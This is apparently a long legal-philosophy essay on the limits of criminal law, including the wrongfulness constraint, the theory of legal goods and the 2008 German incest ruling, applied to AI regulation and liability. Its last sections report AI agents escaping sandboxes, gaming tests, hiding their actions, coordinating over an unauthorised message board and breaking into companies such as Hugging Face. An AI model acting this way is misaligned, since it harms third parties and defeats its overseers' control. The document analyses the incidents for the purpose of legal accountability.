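The moderate form requires distinguishing criminal law from regulation. Pearce does this roughly, by criminal law's special procedure and punishment. The distinction is less clear if Husak is right that a fine meant to disgrace a company is already a punishment.

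The weak form would exclude nothing if everybody had a moral duty to obey every law, since breaking any law would then be wrong. Few philosophers now believe in such a general duty, though Thomas Christiano and others argue that properly democratic laws bind us whatever their content. Pearce replies that few real laws meet these theories' demanding standards of democratic procedure, and that even a democratic law may lose its authority if it is unjust enough. His example is the ban on possessing drugs, which he thinks fails on its own terms and rests on moral views that reasonable citizens may reject.

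In *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018), Duff argues that the weak form either excludes nothing or must specify when a law can make conduct wrong, in which case it is much the same as his own view.

### Minimum wages and household rubbish

Suppose a café pays 11.90 an hour in a country with no minimum wage. The wage is low but not exploitative, and the owner does nothing wrong by paying it. Parliament then sets a minimum of 12. If the owner keeps paying 11.90, she does wrong, because she undermines a common effort to raise the living standards of the worst paid. Before the law, no such effort existed, or at least none that depended on what she paid. The strong form rules out criminalising anything that is wrong only given some law, so it rules out making her underpayment a crime, even if it is deliberate. Pearce, who gives this example without the figures, thinks such offences are often reasonable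 and counts the result against the strong form.

Susan Dimock, a philosopher at York University in Canada, offers a way to keep the strong form. She finds it hard to believe that endangering other drivers, damaging the environment or selling food unfit to eat would be acceptable if no statute forbade it. On her view, an offence is just if it enforces a duty that people already had, and unjust otherwise, so the wrong in a just offence does not really depend on the prohibition. In *The Malum prohibitum—Malum in se Distinction and the Wrongfulness Constraint on Criminalization* (2016), she therefore redefines conduct as malum in se if any just state must prohibit it, and as malum prohibitum if a just state may prohibit it but need not.

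Dimock is right that legislation cannot create a wrong out of nothing. No statute could make it wrong to admire a view, because there is no earlier duty for it to build on. But Pearce replies that the earlier duty is often too vague to settle what anyone must do. People had a duty not to damage the environment before there were any rules on rubbish. Whether leaving a sack of rubbish in a particular place breaches that duty now depends on which sites the state has licensed and protected against pollution. The café owner may always have had some duty to support efforts to help the poor, but she could not have had a duty to pay the minimum wage before the law set one.

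A defender of the strong form must therefore either give up many plausible offences or insist that their wrongness never depended on the law. Pearce objects to the second choice because the state owes people a justification they can recognise, and this one distorts the facts. Treating the distinction as a matter of degree, as Stuart Green has suggested, doesn't help either. Even murder can depend on legal details, such as a maximum time between the attack and the death. If every offence depends partly on the law, the strong form may exclude all of them.

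Legislators can learn something from Dimock without accepting the strong form. If they want to punish Corvane for skipping a required test, they should be able to name the older duty that the requirement makes precise. That is easy here, because people already have a duty not to expose strangers to a serious danger without first checking for it. But it may be hard to find a duty weighty enough to support a conviction for breaking a rule on the format of a quarterly report.

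### When breaking a regulation is wrong

Duff's moderate form allows most regulatory offences, provided the regulation is well designed to serve some part of the common good and its burden is one that citizens can properly be expected to accept. His main example is tax evasion, which is impossible before a tax system exists. Once there is a fair system for funding what the state must do, evasion breaches a civic duty. Parliament may then make evasion a crime because it is already wrong under tax law.

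This says nothing yet about how wrong the breach is. Youngjae Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, addresses that question in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality* (2021). Under American federal law, a person who wilfully gives investment advice for pay without registering can face up to five years in prison, even if there was no fraud and the client understood the risks. Lee proposes to divide an offender's culpability into two parts:

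C_t = C_a + C_d

C_t is total culpability, C_a is the culpability of the act itself, and C_d is the culpability of disobeying the law. Two drivers might both knowingly break the speed limit, one knowing he is driving dangerously and the other reasonably believing he is driving safely. Both are culpable for disobedience, but only the first has much culpability for the act, so he deserves a heavier punishment even though they committed the same offence.

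Lee argues that disobedience is wrong because people have a duty to support just institutions. He takes the idea from John Rawls but applies it case by case, as Duff does, because he finds it implausible that all laws bind in all situations. He also thinks only people who knowingly break a rule disobey it. An offence that convicts people who did not know they were breaking the law therefore cannot be defended as punishing disobedience.

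Suppose three developers skip a required safety test. The first suspects that its model is dangerous. The second knows about the requirement but has strong evidence of its own that the model is safe. The third has equally strong evidence but, through no fault of its own, has never heard of the requirement. On Lee's formula, the first is culpable for the act and for disobedience, the second only for disobedience, and the third for neither. A legislature that attached one long sentence to "failure to test" would punish all three alike unless judges could take these differences into account at sentencing.

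### Tadros's knife case

Tadros has an example that troubles the moderate form. He imagines a society in which many people carry knives, and he makes four assumptions:

1. So many people are armed that carrying a knife for protection is permissible.
2. Regulation without the threat of punishment would not persuade enough people to stop.
3. A criminal ban would persuade them.
4. Once most people have stopped, the fear and danger that a knife causes outweigh whatever it adds to its owner's safety, so carrying one is wrong.

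A ban on carrying knives seems justified because it will make everyone safer. But carrying a knife was not wrong before the ban, and no milder law could have made it wrong. The strong and moderate forms therefore rule out the ban, while the weak form allows it.

Duff replies that the moderate form can permit it too. Once the community has adopted a public-safety regulation against carrying knives, anyone who carries one needs a justification, and self-defence may provide it. The criminal law then punishes only those who carry a knife without needing it for protection. Carrying a knife without that need was already wrong under the regulation, and the criminal ban only changes which individual acts fit that description. For example, a shopkeeper who has a good defence for carrying a knife when the streets are full of them loses it if she still carries the knife when hardly anyone else does.

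Pearce finds a gap in this reply, because people will not all disarm on the same day. In the first weeks of the ban, someone who leaves her knife at home gives up some protection while others are still armed, so she still has a self-defence reason to carry it. But the ban can make everybody safer only if some people go first, and a person who keeps her knife while others take that risk is free-riding on them. Pearce argues that this unfairness can make carrying the knife wrong even in those weeks. Since the unfairness exists only because of the criminal ban, Duff cannot redescribe it as a wrong that existed before the ban.

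Pearce argues that fairness can outweigh self-defence, even though self-defence sometimes justifies killing, because the strength of a self-defensive reason depends on how serious and how close the threat is. A given person is unlikely to be attacked with a knife during those weeks, and under the ban she has to accept extra risk only until others comply.

A second objection is that a civil regulation could create the same duty of fairness. Pearce denies this because the regulation is assumed not to work, and nobody has to make sacrifices for a scheme that will not deliver the benefit. He compares such a regulation to a religious community that asks everyone to pray for the strength to disarm and threatens the disobedient with punishment in the afterlife. The few who disarm cannot complain that everyone else is treating them unfairly.

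A defender of the stricter forms could still claim that people always had a general duty to join effective schemes of this kind. Carrying the knife would then breach a duty that existed before any law, and even the strong form would permit the ban. Pearce admits that he cannot refute this claim, but he finds it contrived. He sees no reason to prefer such a duty to a duty to support just institutions, which would let the law settle what people owe one another.

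Pearce's argument depends heavily on the second assumption. If confiscation or heavy civil fines would disarm enough people, regulation could make carrying a knife wrong, and the moderate form would suffice. Pearce accepts that his assumptions might be false in practice but thinks a theory of criminal law should be able to handle the case in which they are true.

### The price of the weak form

A legislature that relies on the weak form cannot justify criminalising conduct on the ground that it deserves condemnation, because there is nothing to condemn before the law takes effect. Tadros remarks that it would be very odd to ban knives in order to condemn those who carry them, since this would create wrongdoing just to condemn it. Anyone who accepts the weak form must therefore accept some other reason for criminalising, such as preventing harm. Pearce concludes that theorists who value condemnation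 should not treat it as the only reason. Moore holds that the only reason is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and his view fails in the same way.

Pearce thinks the drawback is small. He imagines a company that needs a licence for a profitable venture, where the largest proportionate civil fine is less than the expected profit. The threat of criminal punishment may then be the best way to enforce a very useful licensing scheme, even though operating without the licence is only a minor wrong. Condemning that wrong could hardly be the main reason for the offence. But if the wrong is too small to justify a larger fine, it is hard to see how it could justify a prison sentence. The example would need a further argument to show why proportionality limits the regulator more tightly than it limits the court.

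Gardner worried about offences that exist only to send a message. If conduct is not wrong until the law makes it an offence, the message that it is already wrong would be false, so the offence's sponsors need evidence that it will change what people do.

### Developers who say they have to race

Neither Tadros nor Pearce applies the knife case to AI, so extending it there is an analogy that needs testing. Suppose Corvane and four other developers would all prefer that everyone spend six months testing each new model before release. Each says it cannot wait alone, because the other four would release untested models and take its customers. If that is true, a developer that waits loses customers and protects almost nobody. A criminal ban on early release could change this by holding back the other four. A developer that still released early after the ban could no longer say it was only keeping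 up, and it would be exploiting the restraint of those that had waited.

The cases match so far, and a law could remove the excuse that "everyone else is doing it." But the cases also differ in several ways.

The knife carrier is protecting her life, while Corvane is mostly protecting its market share. The people at risk from an untested model, such as the hospital's patients, are not in the race and gain little from Corvane's winning it. Racing may therefore have been wrong all along, in which case even the strong form would permit the ban. A developer with better motives might say that it has to stay ahead to keep a less careful company from taking the lead. That is closer to defending others and could in principle justify some risk. But each of the five developers can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, and most of them will be mistaken.

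The excuse of competition also covers only what a developer must do to keep up. Competition hardly explains skipping a useful test that takes two days, and it does not excuse lying about test results.

A ban may work faster on AI developers than on people who carry knives. The police have to watch thousands of people who can hide a knife in a pocket, whereas a legislature dealing with five large companies can make them all stop on the same date and check that they have. That shortens the risky period when only some have stopped, although a company that loses its customers in that period may never win them back. With so few companies to watch, large civil penalties might also be enough, and then the moderate form would suffice.

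The analogy is weakest when rivals are abroad. A ban on knives would not make it wrong to carry one if the police could not reach half of the armed people. Suppose that two of the five developers are in a country without a ban and keep releasing untested models. Whether the other three do wrong by racing then depends on how the risks combine. If each untested model has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 41 per cent with five models (1 − 0.9^5) and 19 per cent with two (1 − 0.9^2). Restraint by the three developers then greatly reduces the danger, and any of them that defies the ban is free-riding on a scheme that works. But if all five models would help the same attackers in the same way, and the attackers need only one, a 10 per cent chance of disaster with one model is still 10 per cent with five. Restraint by the three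 then protects nobody, and on Pearce's own principle they owe nothing to a scheme that does not provide the protection it is meant to.

The state could keep the foreign models out of its domestic market, which would answer the complaint about lost customers but would not stop a gang from using them. A legislature that wants to rely on the knife case would therefore have to show which kind of danger it faces and how much of that danger it can prevent.

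### Offences that catch harmless conduct

After several deaths from under-age drinking, a city makes it a crime to let anyone into a bar without checking an official identity document. A bar owner lets in a man with a greying beard who has left his wallet at home. She has committed the offence, but few people would say she did anything wrong.

Like the fixed alcohol limit for drivers, the offence is over-inclusive, because its wording also covers conduct that is not wrong. The reason for this wording is also similar, since a ban on admitting people who "might be under age" would lead to constant argument. Cornford (2017), in *Rethinking the wrongness constraint on criminalisation*, discusses a fixed age of consent in much the same way. The fixed age is a clearer deterrent than a ban on exploitation would be, and it spares young complainants a hearing about how mature they are.

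The difficulty remains even under the moderate form. The rule about identity documents is justified, but following it here would have achieved nothing. On Lee's approach, the owner might be slightly culpable for disobeying the rule if she knew about it. Duff does not give this answer, because he rejects a general duty to obey the law and accepts that some people break justified rules without doing wrong. Even if there were such a duty, a conscientious legislator would still have to ask whether to make innocent conduct wrong.

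In *The Realm of Criminal Law*, Duff proposes separating what statutes define as criminal from what courts punish. The offence can keep its broad wording, provided that courts dismiss harmless cases under a de minimis rule. His model is the Model Penal Code's rule, which also covers harm too slight to deserve a conviction. A court that applied it would dismiss the case against the bar owner. Nobody would then be punished for innocent conduct, and Duff could still treat the wrongfulness test as absolute.

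He does not want to give the owner a formal defence that the customer was obviously an adult, because that would bring back every argument the simple rule was meant to avoid. Under the de minimis rule, people know that they should follow the regulation, and that if they break it they will escape only by persuading an official that their reasons were good enough. *'De Minimis' and the Structure of the Criminal Trial* (Duff, 2023) examines how dismissing a case differs from acquitting the defendant.

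The solution gives judges and prosecutors wide discretion. A judge could no longer rely only on the fact that a driver exceeded the speed limit. For every offence, she would have to work out which harm the law is meant to prevent and whether the defendant's conduct risked enough of it. Lee shows how hard this can be even with drink-driving. The wrong might be driving when one is unsafe, driving when one knows that one is over the limit, or driving after drinking at all, and these are not equally serious. Legal systems that rely on lay magistrates, or that distrust official discretion, may not be able to apply the solution well.

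It may also make legislators careless. They could pass a broad offence, assuming that the courts would protect the innocent, and would rarely hear when the courts failed to. If a woman convicted for harmless conduct complained to them, they could blame her judge. Parliament can debate in public which conduct is bad enough to be a crime, whereas prosecutors usually decide in private whether to drop a case, and voters have little say in those decisions.

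People also need to know in advance what they can be punished for. The bar owner cannot be sure that a judge will agree with her, and the more often judges dismiss cases, the less people can rely on the wording of the offence. Keeping the de minimis rule secret would preserve the deterrent, but Duff rejects secrecy as disrespectful to citizens. He concedes that his proposal could encourage sloppy drafting and make the law less predictable, but thinks these drawbacks may sometimes be worth accepting.

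The proposal would be especially hard to apply to AI offences. Suppose a developer skips the required test because she has a better one, which her model passed. To dismiss the case, a judge would have to decide whether her test was better, which is the technical dispute the simple rule was supposed to keep out of court. The judge would also have to decide the rule's purpose. If it is only to prevent attacks, the developer threatened no harm. If it is also to let outsiders verify developers' claims, she defeated that purpose however safe her model was. A legislature could help the judge by stating the purpose in the statute.

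### Treating the test as a presumption

Cornford and James Edwards both treat the test as a presumption against criminalising conduct that is not wrong. Cornford holds that strong enough reasons can override the presumption, and that they do so for some real over-inclusive offences. On this view a city may keep its rule about identity documents, and even convict an occasional harmless bar owner, if a narrower rule would lead to enough deaths among young people. Duff would also let the city keep the rule, but he would never allow it to convict a harmless owner.

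One advantage of Cornford's view is that legislators who adopt it must openly admit that they expect to convict some innocent people, and must argue that the benefit is worth it. But they give up the assurance that the state will never knowingly condemn someone for conduct that was not wrong. This loss matters more as the sentence gets heavier. A small fine for skipping a two-day test imposes little on a careful developer, who could have avoided it by running the test. A year in prison for the same omission would need far stronger reasons, and on Lee's formula a developer who knew her model was safe has only her disobedience to answer for.

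## Which values a criminal law may protect

Many criminal lawyers, above all in Germany, hold that an offence must protect some value that exists before and apart from the law, such as life, bodily safety, property or honest dealing. On their view, obeying a rule matters only if the rule serves such a value, so disobedience alone is not reason enough to punish a developer who skips a required test on a safe model. A legislature might think it is reason enough, because testing rules work better when every developer follows them.

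A legislature that applies this test asks what the offence protects, not whether the act is wrong. These questions can have different answers. Someone who privately gloats over a stranger's misfortune may do wrong, but he leaves the stranger's life, body and property as they were, so a law against gloating would protect nothing of the required kind. A nurse who takes home a colleague's identical coat by honest mistake interferes with property but does nothing wrong. A law that punished the nurse would protect property by convicting an innocent person.

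### From Birnbaum to Roxin

German lawyers call the protected value a *Rechtsgut*, or legal good. The concept began as a way to justify punishing more conduct, though it now has a liberal reputation. Stuckenberg (2013) explains in *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre* that under Feuerbach's doctrine, which had been the leading one, criminal law could protect only people's legal rights. That left little room for offences against morality, since nobody has a legal right that strangers live decently. In 1834 Birnbaum proposed that criminal law protects goods, which could include moral standards. After the Second World War, reformers instead used the concept to argue that laws against adultery or blasphemy protect no good, and around 1970 West Germany abolished many offences of this kind.

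Claus Roxin, in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny*, defends a concept of legal goods that is meant to limit the legislature. He defines legal goods as all the circumstances and purposes that people need to develop freely and exercise their basic rights, and those that a state built on this idea needs to function. He considers an offence illegitimate if the conduct it covers impairs neither people's freedom to develop nor the institutions that this freedom depends on, such as working courts.

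The definition excludes some real laws. Under the German transplant law that Roxin discusses, a living person could donate a kidney only to a relative or someone close to them, and a doctor who removed one for a stranger committed a crime. Roxin finds no legal good that the offence protects, because the donor consents, nobody else is at risk, and the kidney may save the stranger's life. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the law on the ground that the state may stop people from seriously harming themselves.

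Roxin also gives guidelines that exclude taboos and objects too abstract to grasp from legal goods. Conduct doesn't injure a legal good merely by being immoral, and laws that are mainly symbolic don't protect one. The law may protect feelings only when people fear a realistic threat. For doubtful cases, Roxin borrows three questions from Manfred Heinrich, who asks what a law protects, whom it protects and against what. The rule that Corvane broke clearly protects patients' health and hospitals' property against attackers who might use an untested model.

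A weaker version of the theory treats as a legal good whatever the legislature meant to protect. This helps a judge interpret an unclear offence or decide whether a harmless breach defeated the law's purpose. But it cannot restrain a legislature, because whatever a statute is meant to protect would count as a legal good, including punctual filing in the case of a law against late filing.

Günther Jakobs rejects the view that criminal law protects goods. He argues that a killer's crime consists in denying the norm that people must respect life, and that punishment restores the norm. Criminal law would then protect obedience itself. Roxin replies that we uphold norms to prevent killings, and that upholding them would otherwise be pointless. He thinks Jakobs has since come close to conceding this. Jakobs now accepts that people walk through a park at night only if they expect that nobody will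 rob them, and that a ban on robbery alone does not reassure them.

### The incest decision of 2008

The Constitutional Court considered the theory in a case about siblings. *Erlaubt ist nicht alles, was gefällt …* (Kudlich, 2008) describes how a man and his sister, who was seven years younger, grew up apart, met in 2000 and had four children together. Courts convicted him several times under a provision that punishes intercourse between siblings with up to two years in prison or a fine. He complained that it violated his right to sexual self-determination. Most German teachers of criminal law thought the provision protected only a taboo and expected him to win.

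In *BVerfG 2 BvR 392/07* (2008), the court held by seven votes to one that a criminal law must protect other people or the public by proportionate means, but declined to derive any stricter limit from the theory of legal goods. If a legal good is whatever the legislature chose to protect, the majority reasoned, the concept only restates each statute's purpose and cannot guide legislators. If legal goods exist independently of legislation, someone other than parliament must decide what they are, but the German constitution leaves that choice to elected lawmakers.

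The judges then upheld the offence because it served three aims in combination: preserving families, protecting the weaker partner, and avoiding genetic disease in children. They left open whether parliament may punish conduct merely because it is immoral. Roxin finds it curious that the judges looked for legal goods just after dismissing the theory.

Winfried Hassemer, the court's vice-president and the rapporteur in the case, was the only dissenter (Frommel, 2008, *Geschwisterinzest bleibt strafbar!*). He compared each supposed aim with the wording of the offence. A law meant to protect families from sexual relations between siblings would also cover adopted siblings, siblings of the same sex and acts other than intercourse, but this one did not. It applied only to siblings aged 18 or over, who are typically leaving home, and it did not require either partner to be dependent on the other.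 Hassemer rejected genetic health as an aim because the law doesn't punish other couples whose children face a higher risk of disability. He thought the offence probably protected only moral beliefs, and that a criminal law may not aim directly at building agreement on values. He also doubted that several inadequate aims could add up to an adequate one.

Hassemer's method is useful even to people who reject his theory. If a bill with the stated aim of preventing cyberattacks applied only to developers with foreign owners, anyone could see that its wording did not fit that aim.

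Kudlich partly agrees with the majority, because he thinks parliament may punish only the worst conduct that threatens a good. But he agrees with Hassemer that an offence of abstract endangerment should not protect rather diffuse goods, and he thinks the conduct could deserve punishment only if a child was born. A legislature writing AI law could be tempted to combine abstract endangerment with a diffuse good too, for example by punishing a failure to file a report, which endangers nobody by itself, to protect something as vague as "society".

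Stuckenberg thinks the majority reasoned very poorly about incest but were right about the theory. He argues that calling something a legal good only records that somebody has judged it worth protecting, without giving the reasons for that judgement. He also distinguishes what a legislature should not do from what it legally cannot do, and accepts that a democratic parliament may pass "bad or even stupid laws". Roxin partly agrees. He offers his theory mainly as advice to legislatures, and admits that it is still unclear when an offence that protects no legal good also violates the constitution. The decision therefore does little damage to the theory as an account of what the law ought to punish. The objection that the theory is vague is more damaging. Roxin answers it by quoting a Spanish colleague, Mir Puig, who observes that democracy and equality are vague principles too, and that no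 reasonable person would give them up for that reason.

The theory has nevertheless lost influence. Mitsch (2019), in *Maßstäbe für wissenschaftliche Strafgesetzgebungskritik*, cites Nakamichi's view that the demand for a tangible injury to a legal good no longer plays a decisive role. Kubiciel and Weigend, in *Maßstäbe wissenschaftlicher Strafgesetzgebungskritik*, would instead ask whether a new offence fits the existing structure of criminal law and leaves enough room for people's liberties. Fit is a doubtful guide because, as Green argued against Husak, the existing law may itself be bad.

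### Values that belong to everyone

People who propose an AI offence can rarely name its victims in advance, so they are likely to appeal to collective values. *The Criminal Law of the Free Society* (Donoso Moscoso, 2010) offers a strict theory that would exclude most of these values. It starts from a society of people who are free to associate with one another and derives only two protected goods: ownership of one's body and ownership of external things. This list is much clearer than Roxin's definition, and a law requiring AI testing could still qualify if it reduced violations of those two goods. But the list makes it hard to explain why rigging an election is a crime even if nobody loses any property.

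Roxin's version accepts collective goods as long as they serve individuals. He cites Helmut Frister's view that an injury to an individual good directly impairs one person's opportunities, while an injury to a public good indirectly impairs everyone's. A legislature can therefore test a collective value by asking which individual interests it serves, and whether the value would exist without the regulatory scheme that the offence is meant to support.

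| Value | Interests of persons behind it | Would it exist without the scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Life, health and property | Yes |
| Market integrity | Property and honest dealing | Yes, though regulation settles the details |
| A regulator's ability to see what developers do | Only those that the regulator protects | No |
| Public trust in AI | None, unless the trust is deserved | Yes |
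| Democratic control over AI | Having a say in decisions that affect one | Partly |
| National technological lead | Some people's incomes, and security from attack | Yes |

**Public safety** is the easiest case because it is the safety of many people. Luís Greco, whose proposal Roxin endorses, would not let a legislature name a collective good if impairing it always impairs an individual good too. Under his rule, the testing law protects patients and hospitals, and listing "public safety" as a further protected good would count the same injuries twice. The phrase can also hide that nobody has worked out who is in danger, or how much.

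**Market integrity** satisfies Greco's rule because people can damage it without cheating anyone in particular. If many developers exaggerate how safe their products are, buyers stop believing honest developers, and careful companies lose customers who never relied on a lie. People had an interest in honest dealing long before there were market regulators. But a duty to publish results by a certain date comes from the regulator, so making it a crime to breach that duty needs a further argument.

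**A regulator's ability to see what developers do** depends on the regulatory scheme, because the scheme creates the regulator. But courts are also created by law, and few people think that perjury laws protect nothing. So the test cannot require that an institution be older than the law, only that the reason for protecting it exist independently of the law. For example, a false test result can lead an inspector to approve a dangerous model, which puts people at risk, whereas a report that nobody would ever use protects no one.

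Without this requirement, a legislature could keep adding offences indefinitely, each justified only as protection for the one before. It could create an agency and make it a crime to obstruct it, then a crime not to keep records that might reveal obstruction, and then a crime not to appoint someone to keep the records. Mir Puig similarly objects that Jakobs's theory makes the norm an end in itself rather than a means. The sponsors of each such offence should be able to say which people would be less safe without it.

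**Public trust in AI** is a poor candidate for protection in its own right. Trust in a dangerous product harms the people who have it. If the law protected trust as such, a researcher who truthfully reported a flaw would be attacking a legal good, while a company that hid it would be preserving one. People need reliable products and honest information about them, and an offence can protect those directly. Roxin similarly argues that citizens should be able to trust the state to secure their safety and freedom, but that the law should not protect just any feeling of trust.

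**Democratic control over AI** is harder to judge. People have a serious interest in not being ruled by a private company, and that interest exists independently of any AI statute. Roxin's definition covers the institutions of a free state, so it would support an offence of using an AI system to falsify an election, or of lying to a parliament that is deciding whether to permit a dangerous system. But "democratic control" can also mean that companies do what parliament has told them. Any breach of a statute would then harm a legal good, so the test would exclude nothing.

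A national technological lead doesn't depend on AI regulation, but that alone does not make it a legal good. Some residents earn more because of it, but an ordinary foreign competitor who overtakes them does not wrong them. A scientist who publishes a useful discovery may shrink her country's lead without making anyone less safe. If she gives a hostile army a tool for disabling hospitals, she endangers lives, and the law can punish her for that without treating the lead itself as a legal good.

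### The interest in not feeling vulnerable

Peter Ramsay, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, worries that Husak's constraints may legitimise the laws they were meant to stop, and his worry applies to any list of protected values. In *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship*, he argues that in current politics the law's representative citizen is a potential victim of crime.

Applied to AI, the objection is that if people have a protected interest in freedom from vulnerability, a developer who leaves them unsure whether its model is dangerous has injured them even if the model is harmless. If the developer owed them reassurance, its silence was also wrong. A crime of failing to reassure the public would then seem to protect a real interest and punish a real wrong, and nothing obvious would limit how much reassurance the law could demand. Stuckenberg reports a similar worry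 from Jakobs, who points out that the law can always protect a good a little better but never perfectly.

The best reply is that freedom from vulnerability is not a separate good. Being vulnerable is bad because of what may happen to us, so how bad it is depends only on how serious and how likely the possible injury is. Roxin was not answering Ramsay, but his guideline on fear supports this reply because it requires a realistic threat. Greco's rule would also prevent a legislature from counting a patient's exposure to an attack as an injury on top of the danger to her health. The sponsors of an offence would have to name the injury they fear and show that the offence makes it less likely. An offence that calmed the public without making attacks less frequent would not protect any good.

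Vulnerability can cause losses even if no attack occurs. A hospital that cannot tell which models are safe may pay for backup systems or put off buying software that would help its patients. But a legislature can count these losses of money and care as harms without inventing a new protected interest.

The reply does not fully answer Ramsay. Terrorism and attacks on hospital computers are both realistic threats, so an offence aimed at either can protect life and property and still cover far too much conduct. A bill's sponsors can also choose whichever expert estimate of the danger suits them. The value test can stop a legislature from punishing people merely for causing unease, but preventing excessive punishment for distant or blameless contributions to a real danger depends on the limits the law sets on risk and fault.

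## Fault, companies and harm done by AI agents

Even a real and serious danger can lead to harm that nobody deserves to be punished for. Under Husak's desert constraint, whether the state may punish a person, and how much, depends largely on her fault. Fault is hard to judge when an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with little human supervision, does something no human told it to do.

### From intention to strict liability

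Suppose an engineer at Corvane wants to know whether a new agent can break into computers. She runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep it off the internet. The agent gets out and breaks into a bank. How much blame she deserves depends on the rest of the story:

1. She acted with intention if she set the agent on the bank because she wanted its customers' data.
2. She acted with knowledge if she only wanted a test score, but knew that one of the practice targets was really the bank's own server and that the agent would get in.
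3. She was reckless if she had seen earlier agents get out and ran the test anyway, because repairing the sandbox would have taken a week.
4. She was negligent if she never checked the sandbox for an open connection, as a careful engineer would have.
5. She was not at fault if she made every sensible check and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Only an offence of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could make her guilty.

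Philosophers disagree about whether negligence deserves punishment at all. An engineer who never thought about the connection did not choose to put the bank in danger, so perhaps she deserves to lose her job but not to have a criminal record. The usual reply is that she could and should have thought about it. That seems right for an experienced professional running a dangerous test, but less so for an untrained new employee.

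Strict liability is much harder to reconcile with desert. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), the US Supreme Court has largely confined it to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Where the penalty and stigma are severe, the court presumes that the prosecution must prove fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists as advantages of strict liability that it makes people vigilant, deters others and lets businesses know in advance who bears a risk. These reasons may be enough for a consequentialist, but none of them shows that the careful engineer deserves a conviction.

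### Harm that no human chose

Most AI accidents will involve negligence at worst, and negligence is difficult to apply to AI because people are negligent only about risks they should have foreseen. *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024), written for the Council of Europe, describes a "negligence dilemma". People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it may malfunction and hurt somebody, but they cannot foresee how. One might conclude that they are never to blame, because the system acted on its own, or that they are to blame for whatever it does, because they knew something could go wrong, which amounts to strict liability.

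Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject both. If a zoo director lets a tiger out of its cage and it kills people, he cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody can control a tiger. The animal's unpredictability is the reason he had to be careful. But they think it would be disproportionate to hold everyone who works on an AI system strictly liable, since society benefits from the technology. They suggest that states might punish only people who fell short of state-of-the-art standards or took no reasonable measures to control the risk.

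The tiger is an easy case because everyone knows that tigers attack people. With AI, whether a developer is at fault depends largely on how precisely she must foresee the harm. Requiring her to foresee only that an agent might do something bad would cover every developer, while requiring her to foresee a break-in at a particular bank by a particular route would cover almost none. A sensible rule would require her to foresee the kind of harm. Someone who trains an agent to break into computers can foresee that it may break into somebody's computer if it gets out, but she may have no reason to foresee that it will send blackmail letters.

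Legal scholars writing about self-driving cars use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which no human deserves blame under the usual tests of awareness, foresight and risk-taking. Developers might create such cases on purpose. If the law punished only recklessness, an executive would be safer from punishment the less she knew about her own product. A negligence standard removes some of this advantage, because a court can blame her for not finding out.

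The number of people involved makes fault even harder to locate, a problem Krook calls "many hands". One team at Corvane builds the sandbox, another trains the model, and a third chooses the task and assumes that the first two have talked to each other. Each team may have done its own job adequately, but the danger came from the combination of their work, which nobody was responsible for checking.

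Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal fault. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that was given $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace for an art exhibition in Switzerland. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. That case is fairly simple, because people sent the program to a market where such goods were on sale. They then imagine a similar program that buys necessities for college dormitories. It starts with Amazon, learns from data that other sites are cheaper and that people have a broad idea of "necessities", and eventually buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

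They argue that one could make a coherent case for punishing the AI itself, but that doing so would be too costly and disruptive. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project also rejects punishing AI agents. It would punish only the humans behind them, who may have delegated carelessly or failed to build in a mechanism that makes the agent comply with the law.

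Krook thinks that when nobody is responsible for a crime, the victim is treated unjustly and nothing deters the next crime. To show how often this could happen, he considers five scenarios in which an AI agent organises a crime, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and any hired helpers would be liable. He finds no liability in nine of the 20 combinations. But five of those nine are the agent, and a helper who did not know he was taking part in a crime should be acquitted. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many crimes would have no culprit. A harm without a culprit is also not always a fault in the law. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, the victim may still need compensation, but it would be unjust to punish anyone.

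### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents internally with reduced safeguards. As Slabe recounts, they escaped their sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company. They were trying to cheat on the test and hide what they had done.

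In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and described agents that pursued the test's reward by illegitimate means, kept trying apparently impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation and adopted each other's goals. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

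The attack led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations without anyone at the company noticing. The test environments were open to the internet because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

Slabe writes that if humans had done what OpenAI's agents did, they would have committed a series of crimes. It is less clear that anyone at OpenAI committed one. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone there wanted the attack or knew it would happen, so the remaining possible grounds for criminal fault are recklessness and negligence.

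Running the test with reduced safeguards was not reckless in itself. Developers lower safeguards to find out what a model can do, much as car makers crash cars on purpose, and this is defensible as long as the test stays inside the sandbox. A prosecutor would need to know whether the staff believed the sandbox was secure. A manager who went ahead to save time after somebody had reported a gap in it was probably reckless, but nobody was reckless if everyone reasonably believed that the agents could not get out.

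Negligence would be easier to establish, because there had been at least one warning. Krook mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, though its task did not call for this. A court could find that some kind of escape was foreseeable, even if an attack by 700 agents was not. It would also ask whether anyone was watching, since a person who looked might have seen a message board with 1,200 users, though this depends on what OpenAI's monitoring could show at the time.

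Anthropic's explanation also points to negligence at most, since people who wrongly believe an environment is closed have not knowingly taken a risk. Whether they were negligent depends on how easily they could have checked. Not noticing the intrusions afterwards may have been a separate failure, perhaps by different people. Any developer whose agents escape in the same way in future will have a weaker excuse, because these incidents are now public.

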